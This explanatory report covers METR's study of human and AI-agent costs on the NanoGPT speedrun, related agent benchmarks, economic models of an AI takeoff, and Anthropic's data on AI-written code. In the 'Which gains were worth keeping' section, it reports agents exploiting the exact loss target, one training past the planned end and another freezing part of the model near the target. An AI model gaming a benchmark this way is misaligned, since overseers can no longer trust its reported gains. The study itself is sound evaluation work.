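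The contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved but the remaining ideas were harder to find. Neither felt that experience had made new records quicker on balance. One also estimated spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which the cost figures leave out. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the table. METR's summary describes such background work as only several days, so the true figure is unclear. The estimates also leave out people who tried but never set a record.

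New research from outside the contest may also have kept the cost down, since three of the six records drew on published papers. If each year's papers replace the ideas that contestants use up, contestants can keep making gains at a steady cost while the cost to the whole field rises.

### Two records that broke the pattern

Progress was slow and regular until 2026, when the time began to fall in larger steps. One record combined at least six changes, including less precise arithmetic and a large table of word sequences, and cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. On 28 October, Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds.

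Brunborg's method uses n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens (words or pieces of words). The computers' ordinary processors had been mostly idle during training, so Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, recording which tokens tend to follow each n-gram. The model receives the most common next tokens as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. On rare passages, such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2, but most of the benefit came from ordinary phrases.

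The step from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds equals about 178 successive cuts of 1 per cent. At $2,500 each, these would have cost $445,000, or almost 3,000 hours of work, so the marginal cost fell unless Brunborg needed that long. That price applied to refining a model that had to store everything in its own weights. The lookup table removed that restriction, much as a new formulation did for the mathematical problems in code evolution. But the gain may not carry over to ordinary training, because the finished system depends on a table built from far more text than the model trains on.

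Jumps of this size are also a problem for the expenditure horizon. METR designed the method for problems with fairly smooth progress, where recent costs can be used to estimate the cost of the next 1 per cent. Its estimate of $2,500 applies to the contest up to April 2026.

### What the agents gained

METR ran six models as autonomous agents, each starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000 in tokens and GPU time. The agents had 32 GPUs and could test a program as often as they liked. METR advised them to run a program a few times to try a new idea and eight times to confirm a promising one.

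It then checked the results by running each apparently improved program at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, because they had come from random variation between runs. The other four models kept some of their gains. GPT-5.5's final program was about 1 per cent faster than the starting program and Opus 4.8's was about 1.5 per cent faster, which is roughly what one or two human records achieve.

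If g(E) is the agent's re-validated gain in per cent after spending E dollars, and c is what people pay for 1 per cent, the horizon E* is the point where

g(E*) = E* / c

With c at $2,500, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. At $3,300, Opus 4.8 and a human would both have gained about 1.3 per cent. At $10,000, the human would have gained 4 per cent and the agent 1.5 per cent.

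Because c is so uncertain, METR repeated the calculation with a much lower and a much higher human cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost also gives the agent's gain at that point:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Gain at that point | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
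| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold change in the human cost moves Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, so a horizon in dollars means little without the human cost used to calculate it. METR argues that the ranking of models is more robust. The ranking does hold at the two higher human costs, but at $1,000 GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead.

In the same figures, the agents' cost per 1 per cent rose as spending increased. Between $120 and $3,300, each 1 per cent cost Opus 4.8 about $2,650, close to the human price. If it used the rest of its $10,000, it gained only another 0.12 per cent, at roughly $55,000 per 1 per cent. (The horizon of $14,400 lies beyond the budget and assumes that the curve stays flat.) GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing after $2,300. The apple-picking model predicts this early flattening.

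### Which gains were worth keeping

A faster time helps the project only if the change behind it is sound. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the work of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The maintainer would have merged about 70 per cent of the ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's.

The best change by Opus 4.8 shortened the training schedule and gave its last stage a larger share of the steps, which saved 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 profiled its own training runs, found that loading data was slow and rewrote the loader, which gained 0.4 per cent. The maintainer called this the "coolest one". The rejected changes exploited the exact target, a loss of 3.28. One version by Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end until the loss reached the target, and one by GPT-5.5 froze part of the model once the loss came within about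 0.001 of it. Much of the remaining work was adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them permutations of a few numbers, and the maintainer thought such changes were less useful for other models than typical human contributions.

The human price of $2,500 is for changes that the project accepted, so a fair comparison should count only the mergeable part of the agents' gains. At the horizon, a 1 per cent gain from an agent costs $2,500 by definition. If 60 per cent of the agent's gain is mergeable, each 1 per cent of mergeable gain costs about $4,200, and if half is, it costs $5,000. People therefore become the better choice at a smaller budget than the headline horizons.

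### How far the test setup matters

The agents had 32 GPUs available throughout and probably ran too many experiments. Experiments made up most of the cost, so a more economical setup would have made each gain considerably cheaper, but it would hardly have changed the horizons. Opus 4.8's gain levelled off at about 1.44 per cent, which people could match for $3,600, so even a free run would have raised its horizon only from $3,300 to $3,600. To raise it much further, the agent would have had to find more improvements.

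The horizon is also a poor measure of how much an agent saves. A free agent and one that costs $3,300 would have nearly the same horizon, although the free one saves a lab $3,600 and the other saves nothing at that point. METR therefore also proposes measuring the saving directly, by stopping the agent when another dollar spent on it would achieve no more than a dollar spent on a human.

Prior knowledge is harder to rule out. METR first tried runs starting from record 12, set in November 2024, and found that the models could recall later records. Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and named some of them. METR didn't count those runs as evidence. With record 78 as the starting point, no model showed knowledge of later records when METR asked. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on the contest. Such training could make an agent look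 strong at first, or it could leave the agent less to find, because earlier agents may already have contributed what it learned to the contest.

By March 2026, four official records credited an AI system alongside a person. One of these systems, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. None of the four teams disclosed how much computing it used or how many attempts failed, so their records can't be added to the cost curve. These earlier AI contributions made record 78 a harder starting point for agents than a program that only people had optimised.

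### An earlier crossing

METR had seen human and agent curves cross before. For *RE-Bench* in 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave seven AI research tasks to 61 human experts and to agents running on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same hardware for both. One task was to write a faster GPU kernel, and another was to fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions.

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
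| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Most of these were no better than the starting solution, but a few were excellent, and on the kernel task both models beat all nine experts who tried it. The agents' speed was enough to beat people when time was short, but people gained more from extra time.

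Wijk and colleagues calculated the 32-hour result by taking the best score from separate eight-hour attempts by different experts, rather than having one person work for four days. The doubling therefore comes from having several people try the problem. It is weaker evidence of how quickly one person's progress slows, which is the part of the comparison that matters for marginal cost.

At $150 an hour, Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 on the speedrun equals 22 hours of human work. In *RE-Bench*, people overtook agents somewhere between 2 and 8 hours. The tasks differ, and the speedrun figure includes the agent's GPU time while the *RE-Bench* figure compares hours. If the two were comparable, they would show clear progress in under two years, on a harder starting point.

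In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents could reproduce past speedrun records from descriptions, and the best reasoning models of the time struggled even with detailed hints. A year later, Opus 4.8 found changes of its own that the maintainer wanted to merge.

### Newer models

METR's July study did not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Decoder expects could change the findings. Prime Intellect has since tested all three on a related track of the speedrun, where contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules and similar settings, and the score is the number of training steps. In an earlier attempt in May, Prime Intellect reported that Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. However, those agents could read other people's submissions and tended to stay close to them.

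Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested agents without internet access. They started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54 per cent, Opus 4.8 39 per cent and GPT-5.5 8 per cent. Fable 5 cut steps by 17 per cent, about twice as much as Opus 4.8, so newer models would probably have longer horizons on METR's test too.

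Their costs still rose during a run. The results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* include each agent's score after 24 hours, which makes it possible to compare the first day with the rest:

| Model | Length of run | Hours per 1% cut, first day | Hours per 1% cut, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 8.7 days | 3 | 19 |
| Opus 5 | 2.9 days | 3 | 11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0 days | 7 | 9 |
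| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 days | 6 | 32 |

Fable 5's later gains took about seven times as long as its early ones. Part of the slowdown comes from selection. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the one that looked best after a day, which favours runs with a lucky start. After a day, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, nearly a fifth of Fable 5's first-day gain.

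The late gains still look cheap in money terms. At about $2 per GPU-hour, the rate in SkyPilot's session, 19 hours on eight GPUs costs roughly $300, not counting tokens. This can't be compared directly with the $2,500 that people pay on the main track, because the score ignores how long each step takes, so a change that slows every step still counts as a gain. The agents were also repeating work that people had already done, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs. The fairer comparison is with the contest's first 19 records, which relied on known ideas and cost people about $200 per 1 per cent.

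The strongest models differed from the rest mainly in how they handled noise, which is where GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had failed. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss of eight runs beat a stricter target, which luck alone would achieve about one time in a thousand. It also gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. The best agents tested borderline ideas three times before committing to eight runs, and after each accepted change they checked whether the older ones still helped. Opus 5 set one record by returning to a setting it had already tried under an older version of the program.

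Starting from a recent record is still much harder. In NanoGPT-Bench, an Intology test cited by Prime Intellect, agents get about 2.7 days on eight GPUs without internet access. They make less than a tenth of the progress people made in five months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR's July study tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, so it is still unknown whether the human and agent curves cross for the newest models.

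Neither of METR's two curves describes people working with an AI model, as most researchers now do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a first attempt to measure this, randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, that saved about $540 of labour per person, before accounting for any difference in token costs. Everyone in the pilot had AI help, so it doesn't measure how much either model saves compared with working alone.

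## What do rising costs imply for the speed of an AI takeoff?

Whether AI progress speeds up once AI systems do the research depends on how fast better AI increases the research effort available, compared with how fast the effort needed for each improvement rises. Economists usually compare the two rates with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

### From cost curves to growth rates

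Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability, and let R be research effort. In its simplest form, the Jones model is

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

The number β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, that percentage falls as A rises.

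The effort needed for the next 1 per cent gain is therefore proportional to A^β. If this cost multiplies by q each time A doubles, then q = 2^β, or

β = log₂ q

Suppose a 1 per cent gain costs $1,000 now and will cost $1,740 once efficiency, A, has doubled. Then q is 1.74 and β is 0.8. With constant research effort, each doubling of A would take 74 per cent longer than the last. If each doubling of A also multiplies research effort by m, the next doubling takes q/m times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if m is greater than q.

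In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the compute needed to run a model falls at the same rate as the compute needed to train one, each doubling of A lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so m is 2.

| β | Cost of a 1% gain after each doubling of A | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
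|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 50% less | 1 year |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times as high | 13% less | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 2 times as high | The same | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 2.38 times as high | 19% more | 12.3 years |

Costs rise in every row except the first, but progress still accelerates when β is 0.8. Small differences in the cost curve also have a large effect on how long progress takes. Ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as efficient, take four times as long when β is 1.25 as when it is 0.8.

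The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this model r = 1/β, so progress in the table accelerates when r is above 1.

The calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the useful work they do, but they may duplicate each other's experiments. If doubling their number yields only 1.62 times as much useful work, progress slows even at a β of 0.8, because the next gain requires 1.74 times as much. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that new technology may change how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, so a forecast also has to estimate how quickly that limit rises.

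### Estimates of the return to research

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data before AI does any of the research.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied industries from farming to semiconductors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence: steady growth in such industries takes more and more research. So β is above zero, and constant research effort would produce slowing growth.

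The return can still be high when costs rise. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), cite estimates of r of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for GPUs, but warn that both may be too high. At an r of 5, each doubling of the computing power a dollar buys takes only 15 per cent more research than the one before.

For software, Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI published estimates in 2024 that measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The table lists Epoch's central estimates as Forethought reports them. The last two columns convert them into cost curves and the pace of progress if AI did all the research on fixed hardware.

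| Field | r | Cost of a 1% gain after each doubling of A | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.22 times as high | 39% less |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 1.54 times as high | 23% less |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.64 times as high | 18% less |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.88 times as high | 6% less |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.38 times as high | 19% more |

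Four of the five estimated returns are above 1, but the estimates are imprecise. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. At 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the one before, and at 2.4 it takes 33 per cent less time. The estimates also measure effort by the number of researchers, which leaves out the computation they used. If computation grew faster than the number of researchers, as it probably did in AI, total effort grew faster than the estimates assume and the true return was lower.

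Forethought then adjusts these figures for language models. Better prompting and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, and efficiency measures miss some of the value of new capabilities. Each of these could double r, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. For fixed hardware, Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it takes 29 per cent less time. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, so the range mostly reflects how little the historical data establish.

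Progress could still be fast for a while if the return, r, is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and full automation has cut the first doubling to a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The total gain is about 30-fold in under a year, which Forethought compares to the recent pace of AI progress from software, hardware and spending combined.

### How strong the feedback is now

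AI does not yet do all AI research, so a doubling of efficiency does not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with a condition that has three parts. It describes self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

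Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. The left-hand side is the strength of the feedback loop.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, company staff and AI chips have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The past relationship between computation and scores implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

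With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency doubles the cost of a given percentage gain, so research effort has to double over those 4.5 points. Each point then has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent, or nearly 17 per cent with compounding.

The observed figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not found a clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In 2026 Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent per point, compounded. Each doubling of efficiency then raises research effort by 48 per cent and the cost of a gain by 100 per cent. Without outside growth, each doubling would therefore take about 35 per cent longer than the last.

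A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress as long as people keep adding researchers and chips. If its strength is s, it multiplies the long-run growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − s). The figures above give an s of 0.56 and growth about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark progress roughly doubled in speed, which is a similar increase.

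The calibration could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, below the observed 9. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. Anthropic's staff may also have overestimated their gains.

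The 9 per cent figure is also an average over 16 points, and like the average cost of a change, it can hide a trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, each of those would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing. In a separate note for METR, two of them describe the calibration as a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

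### Why Naam finds the loop weaker

The technology writer Ramez Naam links to the same model but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only 1.8 times by the calculation above.

The difference is mostly about how much AI has raised research productivity. The fourfold gain is what staff reported about their own work, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. It also applies to people, and research needs chips as well. According to one estimate they cite, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total by only 59 per cent:

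| Gain in labour productivity | Share of research it applies to | Gain in effort per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | All | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 4-fold | One third | 2.9% | 5 times |
| 2-fold | One third | 1.5% | 11 times |

These two corrections alone produce roughly Naam's range. A twofold gain is also the top of the 1.4 to 2 times range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Naam's later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), adds that AI completes much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends suggest.

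If Naam is right, feedback currently makes long-run progress only about 11 to 25 per cent faster than it would otherwise be. Naam still expects AI to improve at a remarkable rate, but more because of growing investment than because of self-improvement. The estimate applies to the current loop, though, and the share of research that AI can do is growing.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

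AI could increase the supply of research labour much faster than companies can add chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

Suppose labour and compute matter equally at the start, and labour then increases tenfold while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.6, research effort rises 4.6-fold. If it is 0.5, research effort rises 1.8-fold, and adding even more labour would never raise it to more than twice its starting level. If it is zero, research effort doesn't rise at all.

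*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs must be good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58.

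Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that useful experiments must grow in size with a company's best models. Experiments near the frontier had become more expensive even though each unit of computation had become cheaper. With this measure, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make extra labour useless without more large experiments.

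The two results lead to opposite forecasts. If the elasticity is above 1 and crowding causes no losses, a β below 1 is enough for runaway progress. Runaway progress with an elasticity below 1 requires a negative β, meaning that improvements become easier to make as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

Neither result is strong evidence. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over time. The estimate near zero would be affected most, because a constant ratio means that the number of possible large experiments never changed.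 The higher estimate is also uncertain, since it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu measured compute prices differently.

Forethought gives several reasons why limited compute may not stop an acceleration. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. And some research, such as work on prompting, needs few large experiments.

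Better algorithms don't necessarily let researchers run experiments with less compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, if a company uses better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same compute, testing ideas at that new frontier takes as much compute as before. Small experiments help, but to remove the compute limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones.

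Fixed hardware could also reduce the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If effort triples every year, those rates imply returns of about 0.8 for the largest models and 0.4 for small ones. Some advances may therefore depend on the growth of compute. But researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for different methods if chips became scarce.

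Hardware is unlikely to stay fixed. Better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on chips and data. This adds another feedback loop, which doesn't require better algorithms, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

### Growth spurts and generation time

An acceleration can also begin and then stop. Suppose the computation for training a model is split equally between two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that step makes the whole process 33 per cent more efficient. A tenfold improvement makes it 82 per cent more efficient, and even an infinite improvement would only double it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while the improvable step still uses much of the computation, then stalls unless AI starts to help with the other step.

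Tight limits on possible improvement, such as the limit hardware sets on the speed of GPU kernels, have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with the software that runs models, and less with new architectures, which take large training runs to test. An early acceleration could therefore come from parts of AI development with limited room for improvement.

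The time needed for each round of improvement also limits the speed of a takeoff. In the Jones model with a β of 0.8, if the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this conclusion depends on treating progress as continuous. He instead counts separate rounds of improvement and calls the length of each one the generation time. Designing and training a new model takes months, for example, while rewriting an agent's prompts can take seconds.

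If generation time has any minimum, only a finite number of generations can happen by a given date. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose every generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. After two and a half years, efficiency has risen almost 33,000-fold, but it never becomes infinite. Efficiency can become infinite by a fixed date only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many generations before that date.

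Forethought argues that training could keep getting shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, developers could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. Ord expects such reductions to reach a limit. On this view, automation raises the growth rate from a human pace to a much faster one, which stays roughly constant until growth levels off near a ceiling. Hardware, training data or the current design of neural networks could set that ceiling well below the highest intelligence possible.

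Ord also warns against relying on a β measured over a short period. Whether growth runs away depends on how costs behave at every later level of efficiency, so a favourable value today is limited evidence that it will. A fast takeoff also doesn't require runaway growth. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise kept its shape, a decade of progress would happen each year.

### Lossy self-improvement

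AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects practical friction to keep the loop weak. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI models will become central to their own development but thinks progress will look more linear than exponential. He rejects all three assumptions that an explosion requires: that models can keep improving themselves, that each generation produces larger gains than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency along the way.

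One reason is that adding agents and compute to a problem leads to more repeated work, which is the crowding problem in the Jones model. Another is that current agents do best when they optimize a single score, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, but a useful model has to do well on many measures. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90 per cent of the difficulty is in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, because gains on one task can worsen performance on others.

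The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that researchers' ideas may become more alike if most of them use similar AI models. Individual researchers could then become more productive without the field advancing faster. He also expects people to remain a bottleneck because some essential work is hard to specify as a task.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research has many measures that are easy to check and hard to outgrow. He lists prediction error on unseen text, the number of open mathematics problems a model can solve, and how quickly it masters a new video game. Cindy Wu had objected that choosing measures that AI cannot game is most of the work. Patel answers that learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer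 for translation, but it also worked for text prediction and image generation.

Patel also disputes that a shortage of data would stop the loop. He and Jerry Han compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better architectures did. Most of the improvement came from better filtering and computer-generated text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

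The loops in earlier sections give some support to both sides. Karpathy's agent made gains that carried over to a larger model, while ASI-Arch's small tests poorly predicted the results of larger ones. Even reliable transfer between AI benchmarks would not settle the question because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while skills that are harder to test improve slowly.

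### From small loops to a whole field

The cost curves of small loops give a value of β only if they measure gains in efficiency, such as cuts in training time. The flat curve on Heilbronn's problem is weak evidence about β because the score has no fixed relationship to the amount of computation saved.

The model of interdependent parts by McNerney, Farmer and colleagues can be converted directly into a value of β because it tracks the cost of a product. When the parts are independent and new costs are spread evenly, β is 1, which is the threshold for acceleration if effort doubles whenever efficiency does. When two parts always change together, β is 2 and each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last. These values apply to random search, and a proposer that learns should do better.

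The NanoGPT speedrun also measures efficiency, but the estimate of β depends on the period. A 1 per cent cut in training time cost about twelve times as much in the later records as in the first 19. Training speed went through about two and a half doublings between the midpoints of those two periods, so β was about 1.4. From early 2025 to April 2026 the estimated cost stayed flat, which gives a β of about 0. If research effort had doubled with each doubling of speed, progress would have slowed with a β of 1.4 and accelerated sharply with a β of 0.

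Several features of small loops make costs rise faster than they would across a whole field. One is that their goals are fixed. The speedrun contestants have to reach a set loss on one type of machine, whereas AI developers can switch to another kind of model or source of data when progress slows. Small loops also have fewer options, like an autotuner that can change only tile sizes. Finally, their tests are quick, and a loop that runs hundreds of trials in a day can use up its easy improvements within a week.

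However, tests at the frontier become more expensive as models grow, so the cost of a field's improvements could rise even if the number of trials per improvement stayed constant. Autoresearch would not show this increase because it trains a model for five minutes in every trial.

Borrowed ideas make a small loop's costs look lower than those of its field, as happened in the speedrun. AI research as a whole can borrow some ideas from other fields, but it has to develop most of its own. If a loop runs out of outside ideas, as the speedrun largely did in January 2025, its costs jump, and that jump overstates how quickly the field's own costs are rising.

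The size of these biases is unknown, so a small loop can't be used to estimate β for AI as a whole. It gives better evidence on how much progress comes from running AI agents for longer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the agents' early plateau in the speedrun that longer runs currently produce little extra progress. If the same is true inside AI companies, running more copies of today's models will add little, and any acceleration will have to come from more capable models.

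## What do the AI companies' own records show?

In 2026 Anthropic published evidence on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Some of this evidence measures inputs, such as code merged and experiments run, some measures researcher speed, meaning how much faster people get through their whole job, and some measures output, meaning growth in the models' capabilities. A large rise in inputs can produce a much smaller rise in output, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and experiments also need computation.

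### Merged code and faster experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's main codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The amount of code merged per engineer per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high.

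Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the code also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to it, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

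A merged change also differs from an accepted change in an improvement loop, because it has passed a review but may not have raised any score. Reviewing has become a bottleneck because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic now has an AI reviewer check proposed changes too, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

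Claude has also become much better at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting program is.

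Claude is less reliable at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. If agents run many more experiments but choose them badly, the number of experiments rises much faster than the number of accepted changes.

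For one project, Anthropic published both the spending and the gain. Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and they closed 97 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result. This took 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $190 per percentage point. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, their labour would have cost around $520 per point. Both figures are averages, so they don't show how the cost per point changed as the agents approached the best possible result. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so a gain that Anthropic could use would cost more than $190 per point.

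### From code to researcher speed

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become from the amount of code they merged. The simplest version of the calculation is

researcher speed = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding)

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. An eightfold rise in code would then make them √8 (about 2.8) times as fast overall, even if AI helped with nothing else.

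This formula assumes moderate substitution between code and other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa found that the overall gain stays between 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about substitution. If code and other work are poor substitutes, people shift time from coding to other work as coding gets faster, so they must code at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If the two are good substitutes, people spend nearly all their time coding, and coding four times as fast is enough to produce that much code.

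The calculation is also evidence against a strict bottleneck. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would free only half the day, and code output could at most double. It rose eightfold, so either the extra code partly substitutes for other work or much of it is of little use.

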